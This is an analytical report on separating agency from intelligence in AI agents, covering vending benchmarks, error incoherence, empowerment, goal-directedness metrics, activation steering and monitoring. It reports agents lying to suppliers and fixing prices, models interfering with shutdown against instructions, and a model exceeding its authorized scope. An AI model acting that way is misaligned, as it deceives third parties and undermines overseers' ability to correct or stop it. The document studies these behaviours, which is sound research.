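An agent that finishes a simulated year with more than twenty times its starting money has avoided the early collapses of 2025, but improvement from one model to the next has been uneven. Anthropic presents Claude Opus 4.8 as better than Opus 4.7 across benchmarks, yet Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, says that Claude Fable 5 also underperformed, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Ranking these models by final balance doesn't match Anthropic's own view of which are more capable.

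These differences may have little to do with persistence. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and estimates of the length of task that models can complete have the same weakness. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. These are mostly misjudgments of other people. A post collected by Backlist also notes that the model's system card lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among its failures. Leaving the machine mostly empty and rewriting the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run look more like a loss of direction.

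Training can also change the score by changing which tactics an agent will use, so a model that refuses to lie may end the year with less money even if it is just as persistent. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that Opus 4.6 obtained a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. The agent is prompted to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, which encourages such tactics. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often, and found no case of the other deceptive behaviour it had seen in recent Claude models.

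Andon Labs also ran Opus 4.8 with less reasoning, at the "High" setting instead of "Max", and the model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it reached the limit of its context (the text it can read at once) more than twice as often. Each time, the software shortened the earlier text, and details could get lost. If Andon Labs' tentative explanation is correct, extra thinking made the agent less persistent only because of how the surrounding software handles memory. Giving the agent a larger context at the same reasoning setting would test this.

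### Do capable models fail in a consistent direction?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model's mistakes all point the same way. A model with a stable wrong goal should go wrong in a similar way each time, whereas a model without a stable goal might fail differently on every attempt. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

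$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average.

Suppose two coding models each fail 20% of their tests. The first always fails the same tests, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second fails every test on a random 20% of attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, its average score on each test is 0.8, which gives a squared bias of 0.04, a variance of 0.16 and an incoherence of 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

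Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on tasks ranging from science questions to repairing software. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because harder questions take more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent.

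Models may think for longer on attempts where they are already confused, so the correlation between longer thinking and incoherence doesn't show that thinking longer makes them incoherent. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget themselves, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was in the opposite direction to the correlation, but much smaller.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error.

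The ratio can make a more reliable model look worse. If a model fails each test at random on a fraction e of attempts, its squared bias is e² and its variance is e(1 − e), so its incoherence is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{e^2 + e(1-e)} = 1 - e$$

A model that fails half the time has an incoherence of 0.5, while one that fails 5% of the time has an incoherence of 0.95, even though its variance is about a fifth as large. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence can rise while total error falls. A larger model with higher incoherence may therefore be steadier than a smaller one in every practical respect.

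A more basic objection is that inconsistent mistakes don't imply an inconsistent goal. A good chess player makes different blunders in different games while trying to win all of them. On open-ended tasks, an agent might also pursue one goal by many routes and so produce very different outputs. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs tasks with clear right answers. They also warn that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, bias could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable.

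The experiments don't directly measure persistence, because nobody pushes the model off course and then checks whether it returns. But Hägele and colleagues make an observation that connects the two. Random errors accumulate over a sequence of actions unless something corrects them. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1. After 100 steps without correction, the variance is 100. An agent whose steps are ten times more precise, in the sense that each adds a variance of only 0.1, reaches 10. But if the first agent removes half of its accumulated error before each step, its variance never exceeds

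$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 1.33$$

Over a long task, regularly checking for and correcting errors, even crudely, can help an agent more than making each step much better. But the agent must be able to detect its errors, and the vending agents that assumed their goods had arrived could not. Hägele and colleagues reduced inconsistency by averaging many answers to the same question. That works for an exam, but an agent usually can't undo and retry an action such as sending an email.

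### Did models try to avoid being shut down?

In 2025, researchers observed that some language models in tests sometimes interfered with attempts to switch them off before they had finished a task, even when they were instructed to allow it. This behavior concerns self-maintenance, at least on the surface, unlike goal drift or a failing vending business.

The models may have been preserving themselves, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests they might. Or they may have given the instruction to complete the task more weight than the conflicting instruction to accept shutdown. Stating clearly that the shutdown instruction took priority greatly reduced the behaviour and eliminated it in some models, which suggests that conflicting instructions explain much of it. The remaining cases are harder to explain this way, but a model can also disobey a clear instruction because training has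 strongly rewarded it for finishing tasks.

Menon and colleagues found that models differ widely in how they resolve conflicts between instructions, even when nothing threatens to stop them. They gave each agent one goal in its system prompt and the opposite goal in the next message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the later message. So a model that ignores one of two conflicting instructions need not have any tendency to protect itself.

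Models' answers about shutdown aren't a reliable guide either. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. This is evidence that the model has no stable attitude to shutdown, but a model's answers may not match what it does during a task.

The two interpretations also overlap. An agent that blocks a shutdown to finish its task is maintaining itself, whether or not it values its own existence. The interpretations differ on how general this behaviour is. If the agent resists only to finish its task, it should stop resisting once the work is done or once it has learned that another copy will finish it. Continued resistance would need a different explanation, such as a habit from training or a goal that extends beyond the task.

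## How could agency and intelligence be measured separately?

As with Vending-Bench, the final score on a long task usually doesn't show whether an agent failed because it misjudged something or because it gave up. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Boddy and Joseph, in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, count METR's test among the benchmarks that mix agency with intelligence.

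Suppose a task has N steps. At each step an agent makes a mistake with probability e, and it notices and repairs a mistake with probability c. Any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds half the time when

$$\big(1 - e\,(1-c)\big)^N = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Agent A makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none, so it can manage 69 steps. Agent B makes half as many mistakes and also repairs none, so it can manage 138. Agent C makes as many mistakes as A but repairs half of them, so it can also manage 138. A test of finished tasks gives B and C the same time horizon, even though B does better than A by making fewer mistakes and C does so by recovering from them.

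*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate tests for an agent's reliability, such as checking whether repeated runs go the same way and whether performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions change. The paper calls all its dimensions of reliability independent of raw capability because greater capability doesn't automatically improve them. They are independent mainly by definition, so more capable agents might still turn out to be more reliable. One dimension is whether a system can recognize when it is likely to fail, which is a form of prediction and therefore part of intelligence as defined in this report.

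### Two scores for one room

The heated room is simple enough to score for both prediction and persistence. Suppose steady heating keeps it at 20°C in settled weather. One night the outside temperature drops by 10 degrees, when a forecaster had predicted a drop of 9.5. Someone also opens a window, which nobody predicted, and the room loses as much heat as it would if the outside temperature fell another 4 degrees. Without extra heating, the room ends up 14 degrees too cold.

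A thermostat with G/K = 9 reduces any shortfall to a tenth. A heater that instead follows the forecast supplies enough extra heat to offset 9.5 degrees, whatever the room's temperature.

| Device | Error in the weather forecast | Final shortfall | Share of the disturbance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No forecast | 14° | 0% |
| Forecaster wired to nothing | 0.5° | 14° | 0% |
| Thermostat (feedback) | No forecast | 1.4° | 90% |
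| Forecast drives the heater | 0.5° | 4.5° | 68% |
| Forecast and feedback together | 0.5° | 0.45° | 97% |

Forecast accuracy and persistence are separate scores because neither determines the other. With the same forecast, the room can be 14, 4.5 or 0.45 degrees too cold, and the thermostat, which predicts nothing, holds the temperature better than the forecast-driven heater. But prediction does help keep the room warm when it controls the heater. A perfect weather forecast would reduce the smallest shortfall from 0.45 to 0.40 degrees, but would make no difference in a room where the forecaster isn't connected to anything. If the forecaster were connected backwards, the heater would supply less heat before the cold arrived, and without feedback the room would end up 23.5 degrees too cold.

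The prediction score also depends on what the forecaster is supposed to predict. The forecaster's error is half a degree if the target is the weather, but 4.5 degrees if the target is everything that cooled the room.

### Recovery after graded disturbances

The most direct way to measure persistence is to disturb a system by increasing amounts and record how often it recovers. If y is the outcome, y* is its target, ε is the error we will tolerate and T is the time allowed, the score for a disturbance of size d is

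$$R(d) = P\big(\,|y_T - y^*| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{disturbance of size } d\,\big)$$

We can then summarize the results as the largest disturbance from which the system recovers at least half the time. If we tolerate an error of 2 degrees, the room with the thermostat can withstand 20 degrees of cold, provided the heater is powerful enough. With the thermostat's sensor jammed, it can withstand only 2. The difference of 18 degrees is the thermostat's contribution. Subtracting what the system withstands with its response disabled keeps passive stability from counting as agency. A boulder has no response to disable, so it withstands the same amount of rain in both tests and the difference is zero.

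The score applies to one kind of disturbance at a time. A cold night, a broken valve and a misleading email have no common unit, so a single figure for agency would require a list of disturbances and a weight for each. Legg and Hutter faced a similar problem when they weighted environments by simplicity. Recovery may also depend on prediction. A robot that knows the streets will get past more closed roads than one that doesn't, so its score measures how well it persists but not how much of that is due to intelligence.

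*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) includes a recovery test that requires little prediction. Language models were asked to build a tower from 15 simulated blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding requires no new plan, so a model that gives up probably isn't doing so for lack of one. But a model that rebuilds might only be continuing from habit. In another of the paper's tests, which counts how often a model measures a block, weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could reflect a loop rather than determined effort.

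### Viability and the value of information

Self-maintenance needs a score for how well the system itself has survived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use a quantity they call viability:

$$V = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x after a chosen period. Viability is the negative of entropy, so it is zero when the system is certain to be in one state and falls as the probability spreads over more states. Organisms can live in only a minute fraction of the states their matter could take. One estimate puts the number of possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms at about 2^46,000,000 times the number that form a living bacterium. A bacterium whose state is very uncertain is therefore almost certainly dead.

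However, a system can be in a predictable state and still be dead or broken. Suppose a robot has only two states, working and broken. Its viability is −0.47 bits whether it has a 90% or a 10% chance of working. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this drawback and suggest that one could instead use the probability that the system is in a state where it can keep maintaining itself. This requires a list of those states, which would be extremely hard to draw up for a bacterium. For the heated room, we only have to choose a temperature range.

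Viability alone would also give a rock a high score, because rocks change so slowly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore measure how much a system's survival depends on its information about its surroundings. They compare its viability under normal conditions with its viability after an intervention that scrambles this information:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{normal}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble within a year, and moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean makes little difference over an hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if someone moves it to a different forest, because its memory of the hiding places becomes useless. A bacterium gathers information as it swims, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead scramble the information as it comes in. This generalizes the test of whether a room stays warm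 when its thermometer sticks.

The method also distinguishes having information from using it. Suppose an animal has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. Scrambling the 1,000 bits does no harm, so only one of its 1,001 bits counts as useful. Information can even have negative value. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it may have as much information as a normal one, but would live longer without that information.

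ΔV is therefore a useful measure of how persistence depends on information, but it doesn't fully capture self-maintenance. A cell that repaired its membrane on a fixed schedule would be maintaining itself, yet scrambling its information about its surroundings might not affect its persistence. The results also depend on where the researcher draws the system's boundary, which starting conditions the test includes and how long it lasts. For example, a bird's memory of where its food is has little value over a minute but a great deal over a winter.

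### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper from 2005, defined it as the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. For actions A and the next observation O, it is

$$\max_{p(a)}\; I(A_t;\,O_{t+1})$$

The quantity I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the action gives about the observation. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions. An agent's empowerment is log₂ n bits if each of its n actions leads to a different observation, and zero if they all lead to the same one.

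In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) calculated empowerment for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave.

At the start, going left and going right both give an even chance of cheese or shock. Because they lead to the same distribution of observations, they count as one option, so the agent has two options in total and an empowerment of 1 bit. After visiting the cue, it can tell all three actions apart, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If it enters an arm first, its later actions make no difference and its empowerment is zero. Wilson and colleagues describe these three cases as intermediate, high and low agency.

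But the same agent receives all three scores, so empowerment describes the agent's current situation more than a lasting trait. Empowerment is also a poor way to measure agency separately from intelligence, because the increase from 1 to 1.585 bits comes entirely from knowledge. Wilson and colleagues distinguish the control an agent believes it has from the control it really has, but the two are equal in their maze because they gave the agent correct beliefs about how the maze works.

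Empowerment also counts what an agent could do, even things it would never choose. Wilson and colleagues consider replacing this potential empowerment with an actual version that accounts for the agent's preferences. An agent that always wants cheese would then score zero, since it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Reliably pursuing one result would lower the score, when it should raise a measure of persistence.

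The score can also change with how the observations are described. Wilson and colleagues note that a standard software version of the maze also gives the agent its position. Each action then produces different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start, before the agent has learned anything about the cheese.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies empowerment to language models by using written records of their behaviour to estimate how much information their actions carry about later states. It proposes empowerment as a stand-in for agentic capability. If every outcome is equally likely to be the rewarded one, an agent with more empowerment can expect more reward. This link to reward may make empowerment a convenient general test, but it brings back the problem of measuring agency by success.

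### Goal-directedness

Other measures quantify how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

To calculate it, they imagine agents that pursue a given goal with different levels of reliability but are otherwise as random as possible. They find the imagined agent that best predicts the real one's choices, and then compare its predictions with those of someone who thinks every action is equally likely. For a single choice among n actions, the result is

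$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability that the imagined agent chooses action a in situation s, and β sets how reliably it picks the better action. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so

$$\text{MEG} = 0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

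A mouse that always heads toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that chooses by tossing a coin scores zero, as does any system whose actions can't affect the goal. A mouse that heads away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that heads toward it 80% of the time, because avoiding cheese that reliably is no more likely to be an accident than finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

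MEG doesn't require planning, so a thermostat that always switches the heating correctly could get a perfect score. But it doesn't distinguish weak pursuit of a goal from lack of ability. A mouse that always tries to reach the cheese but misjudges its direction 20% of the time scores the same as one that always smells where the cheese is but ignores it 20% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues' experiments show the same dependence on competence. In a small grid, an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it toward the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. They also made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. The score for that goal fell even when the agent played perfectly, because more behaviors would have reached the goal, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming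 at it.

The choice of variables also matters. With a broad enough set of possible goals, any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness toward the text it writes reveals little. MEG also describes behaviour in the situations the agent normally meets, so two nearly identical agents can score very differently if an early choice takes them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could change the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, to distinguish a real goal from one that merely happens to fit the agent's behaviour.

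### Allowing for ability

Everitt and colleagues try to remove ability from the score by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R is the average result on a task. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. One model measures blocks well enough to build an 18 cm tower but builds only a 17 cm one. It gains 2 cm over random choice when it could have gained 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. Another model measures less accurately and could build only a 17 cm tower, so if it does build one, its goal-directedness is 1.

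Everitt and colleagues estimated ability by first testing each part of a task on its own. In the tower task, the models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error of about 10%. The researchers asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall the model's towers would be if it chose the two tallest blocks based on estimates with errors of the same size.

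All the models took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height, while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when it was given the arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

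The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this order also matched their ranking in the falling-tower test, so using one's abilities and recovering from setbacks may be related but not identical. The models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about current models from their scores, but researchers could test newer ones with the same method.

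The method's main assumption is that a model tries harder on the short tests than on the full task. If the model also makes little effort on the short tests, its ability will look lower than it is and its goal-directedness higher. Combining several skills may itself be a skill, so a low score could still reflect a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always knew how to approach the full task, sometimes after a hint. A model might also stop early because training has taught it to be quick, so a low score for the assigned goal doesn't mean the model has no goals.

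### Monitoring the link between actions and results

Hafez and Nazeri measure how closely a system's situation, actions and results are connected. For a state S, an action A and the next state S′, they define bi-predictability as

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;\,S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

P is how much knowing the state and action reduces uncertainty about what happens next, divided by the total uncertainty of all three. It can't exceed 1/2 outside quantum physics. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, scored about 0.48, and programs trained to control a running robot called HalfCheetah scored about 0.33. Hafez and Nazeri attribute the lower score to the freedom to act, so a higher P does not mean more agency.

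They say that a system has agency when it meets three conditions:

- Choice: its state doesn't fully determine its action, or H(A | S) > 0.
- Effect: its action affects what happens next, or I(A; S′ | S) > 0.
- Asymmetry: predicting the result from the state and action is harder or easier than working backwards from the result.

An intelligent system must learn, monitor its own P, and change what it can observe and do when P gets worse. The HalfCheetah programs learned during training, but they can't do the other two.

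No deterministic controller can meet the choice condition when S includes everything that determines its action. A thermostat therefore has no agency, however well it keeps a room warm. If its designer made it switch the heating at random 1% of the time, it would meet the condition but control the temperature less well. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and would lose its agency if a user turned this randomness off. A coarse description of the state can also make a deterministic program appear to choose. Hafez and Nazeri sorted each of HalfCheetah's measurements into three ranges, so such a program could act differently in two situations that this description treats as the same.

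The effect condition works poorly for good regulators. If a controller keeps a room at exactly 20°C, the next temperature never varies, so the controller's actions carry no information about it. Both the effect and P are then zero, even though the room would cool at once if the controller stopped. Empowerment avoids this problem because it includes the effects of actions the controller could take but doesn't.

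In their main experiment, Hafez and Nazeri let trained HalfCheetah programs run normally and then introduced one of eight disturbances, such as a push, 10% stronger gravity or small sensor errors. A separate monitor tracked P, the two directions of uncertainty and the difference between them. It counted a disturbance as detected if any of these four measures moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average. The monitor detected 89.3% of disturbances, with a median delay of 42 measurement windows. The same rule applied to the program's reward detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows.

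This comparison favours the monitor because any of its four signals can raise an alarm, while reward is a single signal. Hafez and Nazeri don't report how often either method raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Each run allows about 120 non-overlapping windows after the disturbance starts. If a signal varied at random in a bell-shaped distribution, it would cross the alarm threshold at least once in about 28% of runs. At least one of four unrelated signals would cross it in about 73%. The monitor's signals are closely related, so its rate would probably lie between these figures, and some of the reported detections could be false alarms. The number of runs is also unclear. Hafez and Nazeri say they excluded five of their 21 trained programs from the detection analysis, yet they report 168 trials, which equals 21 times eight.

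Even an accurate monitor would not measure persistence, because the experiment didn't test whether the robot recovered. Hafez and Nazeri propose that the monitor could filter the robot's inputs or hold back its actions after an alarm, but they haven't tested this. They also inserted contradictions, changes of subject and irrelevant remarks into conversations between language models, and their measures flagged all of them. But P was significantly related to another model's ratings of the replies in only 15 of 34 test conditions, so detecting that a conversation has changed doesn't show that it has got worse.

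### Looking inside a model

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency from a language model's internal activity instead of its results. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking people for help.
- Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal by changing strategy when something blocks it.

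They intend these to be separate from intelligence, but two of them partly depend on it. They describe independent operation as making reasonable assumptions from the available information, which a model with poor judgment can't do. Finding a new strategy after a failure also requires some idea of what might work. Preference rigidity is easier to separate, since a very simple program can make the same choice every time.

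As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to estimate some property, such as whether the model is persisting with a goal. Researchers train the probe on examples where they already know the answer. Earlier work used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Boddy and Joseph suggest doing the same for agency, with a "slider" for each dimension that changes the activations h in one layer:

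$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here v is the direction in the activations that a probe associates with, for example, more persistence, and α is how far to push the activations in that direction. A second probe estimates the model's agency from the result, and a controller adjusts α to bring that estimate to a chosen level and hold it near there, much as a thermostat does with temperature.

Boddy and Joseph have not tested these probes or sliders. A probe might respond to text about persistence, such as a story about a stubborn explorer, rather than to the model's own tendency to persist. Adjusting the activations might also change the probe's reading without changing what the agent does. A researcher would therefore have to check the slider against behaviour, for instance by testing whether a model with a higher setting rebuilds a fallen tower more often.

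*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from an agent's behaviour and its internal representations. It first tests the agent's abilities, because an agent that always fails may be unable to do the task. It then changes the environment in controlled ways and uses probes to look for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. Researchers can then judge the agent's actions against what it appears to believe. For example, an agent that walks into a wall because it represents a door there has a different problem from one that represents the wall correctly and still walks into it.

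### A study that varies both

A study could vary an agent's model and its control program separately to find out whether agency and intelligence affect each other. It could simulate a delivery robot that uses a language model to plan routes, and combine three models of different ability with three control loops. One loop would get a route from the model only once, another would check the robot's progress every ten minutes and get a new route if necessary, and the last would check every minute. The researchers would test all nine combinations on the same streets.

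To score prediction, researchers could give each model a map and a list of road closures, and ask how long several routes would take and which would fail. The robot would stay parked so that the control loop couldn't influence the answers. To score persistence, they could close one, two, four or eight roads during a delivery and record how often the robot still arrived on time. Deliveries without closures would show whether the robot could do the task at all.

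In half the trials, the robot would receive a message that the road ahead was closed. In the rest, it would have to work this out from its lack of progress. If a better model helped only in the trials without a message, it would be better at recognizing the problem but not at continuing after a known setback.

Some trials should also reward the robot for stopping or changing course. If the customer enters a new address, a robot that keeps driving to the old one shouldn't earn points for persistence. Self-maintenance needs its own trials, in which the battery runs low or the planning software crashes, because a robot that is good at finding its way around closures may still let its battery run out.

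With few trials, chance can easily hide a real difference or produce a false one. If a robot succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points over five runs and 5 points over 100 runs.

Before seeing the results, the researchers would also have to decide how to compare improvements. In the heated room, the forecast reduces the shortfall by 9.5 degrees without feedback (from 14 to 4.5), but by only 0.95 degrees with feedback (from 1.4 to 0.45). The forecast helps ten times as much without feedback if improvement is measured in degrees, but equally if it is measured as a proportion, since it removes 68% of the shortfall in both cases. The researchers could therefore conclude from the same results that prediction and feedback interact strongly or not at all.

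The last part of the study would change one property and check whether the other changes too. The researchers could keep the model and loop fixed, turn up a persistence slider, and test whether the robot copes with more closures while its forecasts stay equally accurate. As a control, they should also push the activations equally far in random directions, since any large push might damage the model. Then they could return the slider to its original setting, train the model to forecast traffic better, and test whether the robot copes with more closures.

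If better forecasts do improve persistence, repeating the test with the loop that asks for only one route would help explain why. If the improvement appears only when the robot can ask for new routes, it must depend on the loop. If persistence doesn't seem to change, the true effect could still be too small for the study to detect. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how small an effect to treat as none, such as a difference of less than half a road closure.

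## What would separate measures change for AI safety?

A system can be dangerous because of what it can work out or because of what it keeps trying to do, and these dangers call for different precautions. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI withheld the model because of its behaviour, not a lack of capability. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that two months later the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own pauses in testing and releasing models when they called for tighter rules.

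A model can leave its authorized scope because it misjudges where the scope ends, or because it recognizes the limit and goes past it to finish a task. Better judgement would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, since a more capable model would find more ways past the limit. A developer could use separate measures to tell which problem a model has.

### Persistent machines with little intelligence

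Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that machines could become dangerous well below superintelligence if they acquired the kind of agency that living things have. He defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, which is narrower than persistence. His model is the bacterium, which uses energy from its surroundings to maintain and reproduce itself. Evolution produced such organisms long before intelligence, and they can do great harm without it.

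One of his examples is a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that such a machine could spread like zebra mussels or smallpox if it could also produce its own replacements. He therefore wants engineering standards that stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment. He also proposes energy audits of digital systems, to detect any agency that has already emerged, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology. A program modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life would look for unexplained patterns in the internet's flows of energy and information.

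Much of this argument depends on whether the robot can make its own replacements. A bacterium builds all its parts from simple chemicals, but a robot needs motors and computer chips, which come from factories with long supply chains. Engineers might one day build a machine that doesn't need such factories, but they would have supplied a great deal of intelligence in advance.

Computer worms are a better test because they already exist and can be copied without a factory. SQL Slammer, a worm of only 376 bytes, spread in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses without checking what was there. The worm reached most of the world's vulnerable computers within about ten minutes, and its traffic disrupted cash machines and airline bookings. Slammer did no planning, so it supports Hossaini's claim that a self-spreading system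 can do harm without intelligence.

It also shows how a lack of intelligence limits persistence. Suppose each infected computer infects two others before someone cleans it. One copy becomes about a thousand in ten generations, and deleting a few hundred barely matters. But if administrators then repair the flaw on 60% of computers, each copy infects only 0.8 others on average, and a thousand copies dwindle to about a hundred over the next ten generations. The worm can survive losing many copies, but it can't respond to the repair by finding new flaws. That takes intelligence, and a worm that could do it would be much harder to stop.

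Hossaini's own definition probably excludes worms. He compares computer viruses to biological ones, which are inert outside a cell, and places them on the border between the physical and the organic. He says computer viruses don't mutate spontaneously, as far as anyone knows, but could become dangerously unpredictable if they did. Random changes to a program usually break it, so mutation alone might not produce much.

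His energy rules would miss worms too. A worm runs on the electricity already powering its victims' computers, so a ban on harvesting energy wouldn't affect it, but the ban could rule out a harmless solar-powered weather buoy. An energy audit might not find a worm either. If a data centre uses 100 megawatts and its demand varies unpredictably by 1%, a program could occupy 2,000 servers of 500 watts each without standing out. Monitoring network traffic, the other half of his search, would have detected Slammer easily. It would be more useful than either method to test persistence directly by releasing the program in an isolated network, removing copies, repairing flaws, and recording which of these it survives.

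### A predictor with nothing to pursue

The opposite case is a highly intelligent system with as little agency as possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could estimate how an experiment would turn out or what an agent would do next, but it would have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help scientists choose experiments, to check the actions of AI agents, and eventually to help people build more intelligent systems safely.

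"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" defines agency as a system's ability to achieve goals autonomously, which depends on the actions available to it, how directed it is toward goals, and its intelligence. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has almost no means of acting. Because intelligence is one of the three factors, a limit on agency in this sense could also limit intelligence. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to keep the intelligence and remove the other two factors.

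*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might achieve this. Scientist AI would learn from statements that record who made each claim, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue human text. If a character in a story writes "I must not let them switch me off", the training data would record that the character wrote it. The system would have to explain that fact, and it would not be rewarded for writing the sentence itself. For an ordinary claim, it would also have to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

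The second requirement is that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone receives it. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because customers saw the prediction and withdrew their money. Rewarding the system for being right would also reward it for causing the failure. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, and later events could be used only as observations in a future training run. Developers also couldn't choose between versions of the system by how well their predictions turned out after release. A company might find this rule hard to follow, because companies normally drop the versions that customers like least, and doing so would also select versions by what happens after release.

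A guardrail would then decide whether to release an answer or, when it monitors another system, whether to allow an action. It compares the chance of a harm H in each case on a logarithmic scale and blocks the answer when

$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid \text{release})}{1-P(H \mid \text{release})} - \ln\frac{P(H \mid \text{withhold})}{1-P(H \mid \text{withhold})} > \alpha$$

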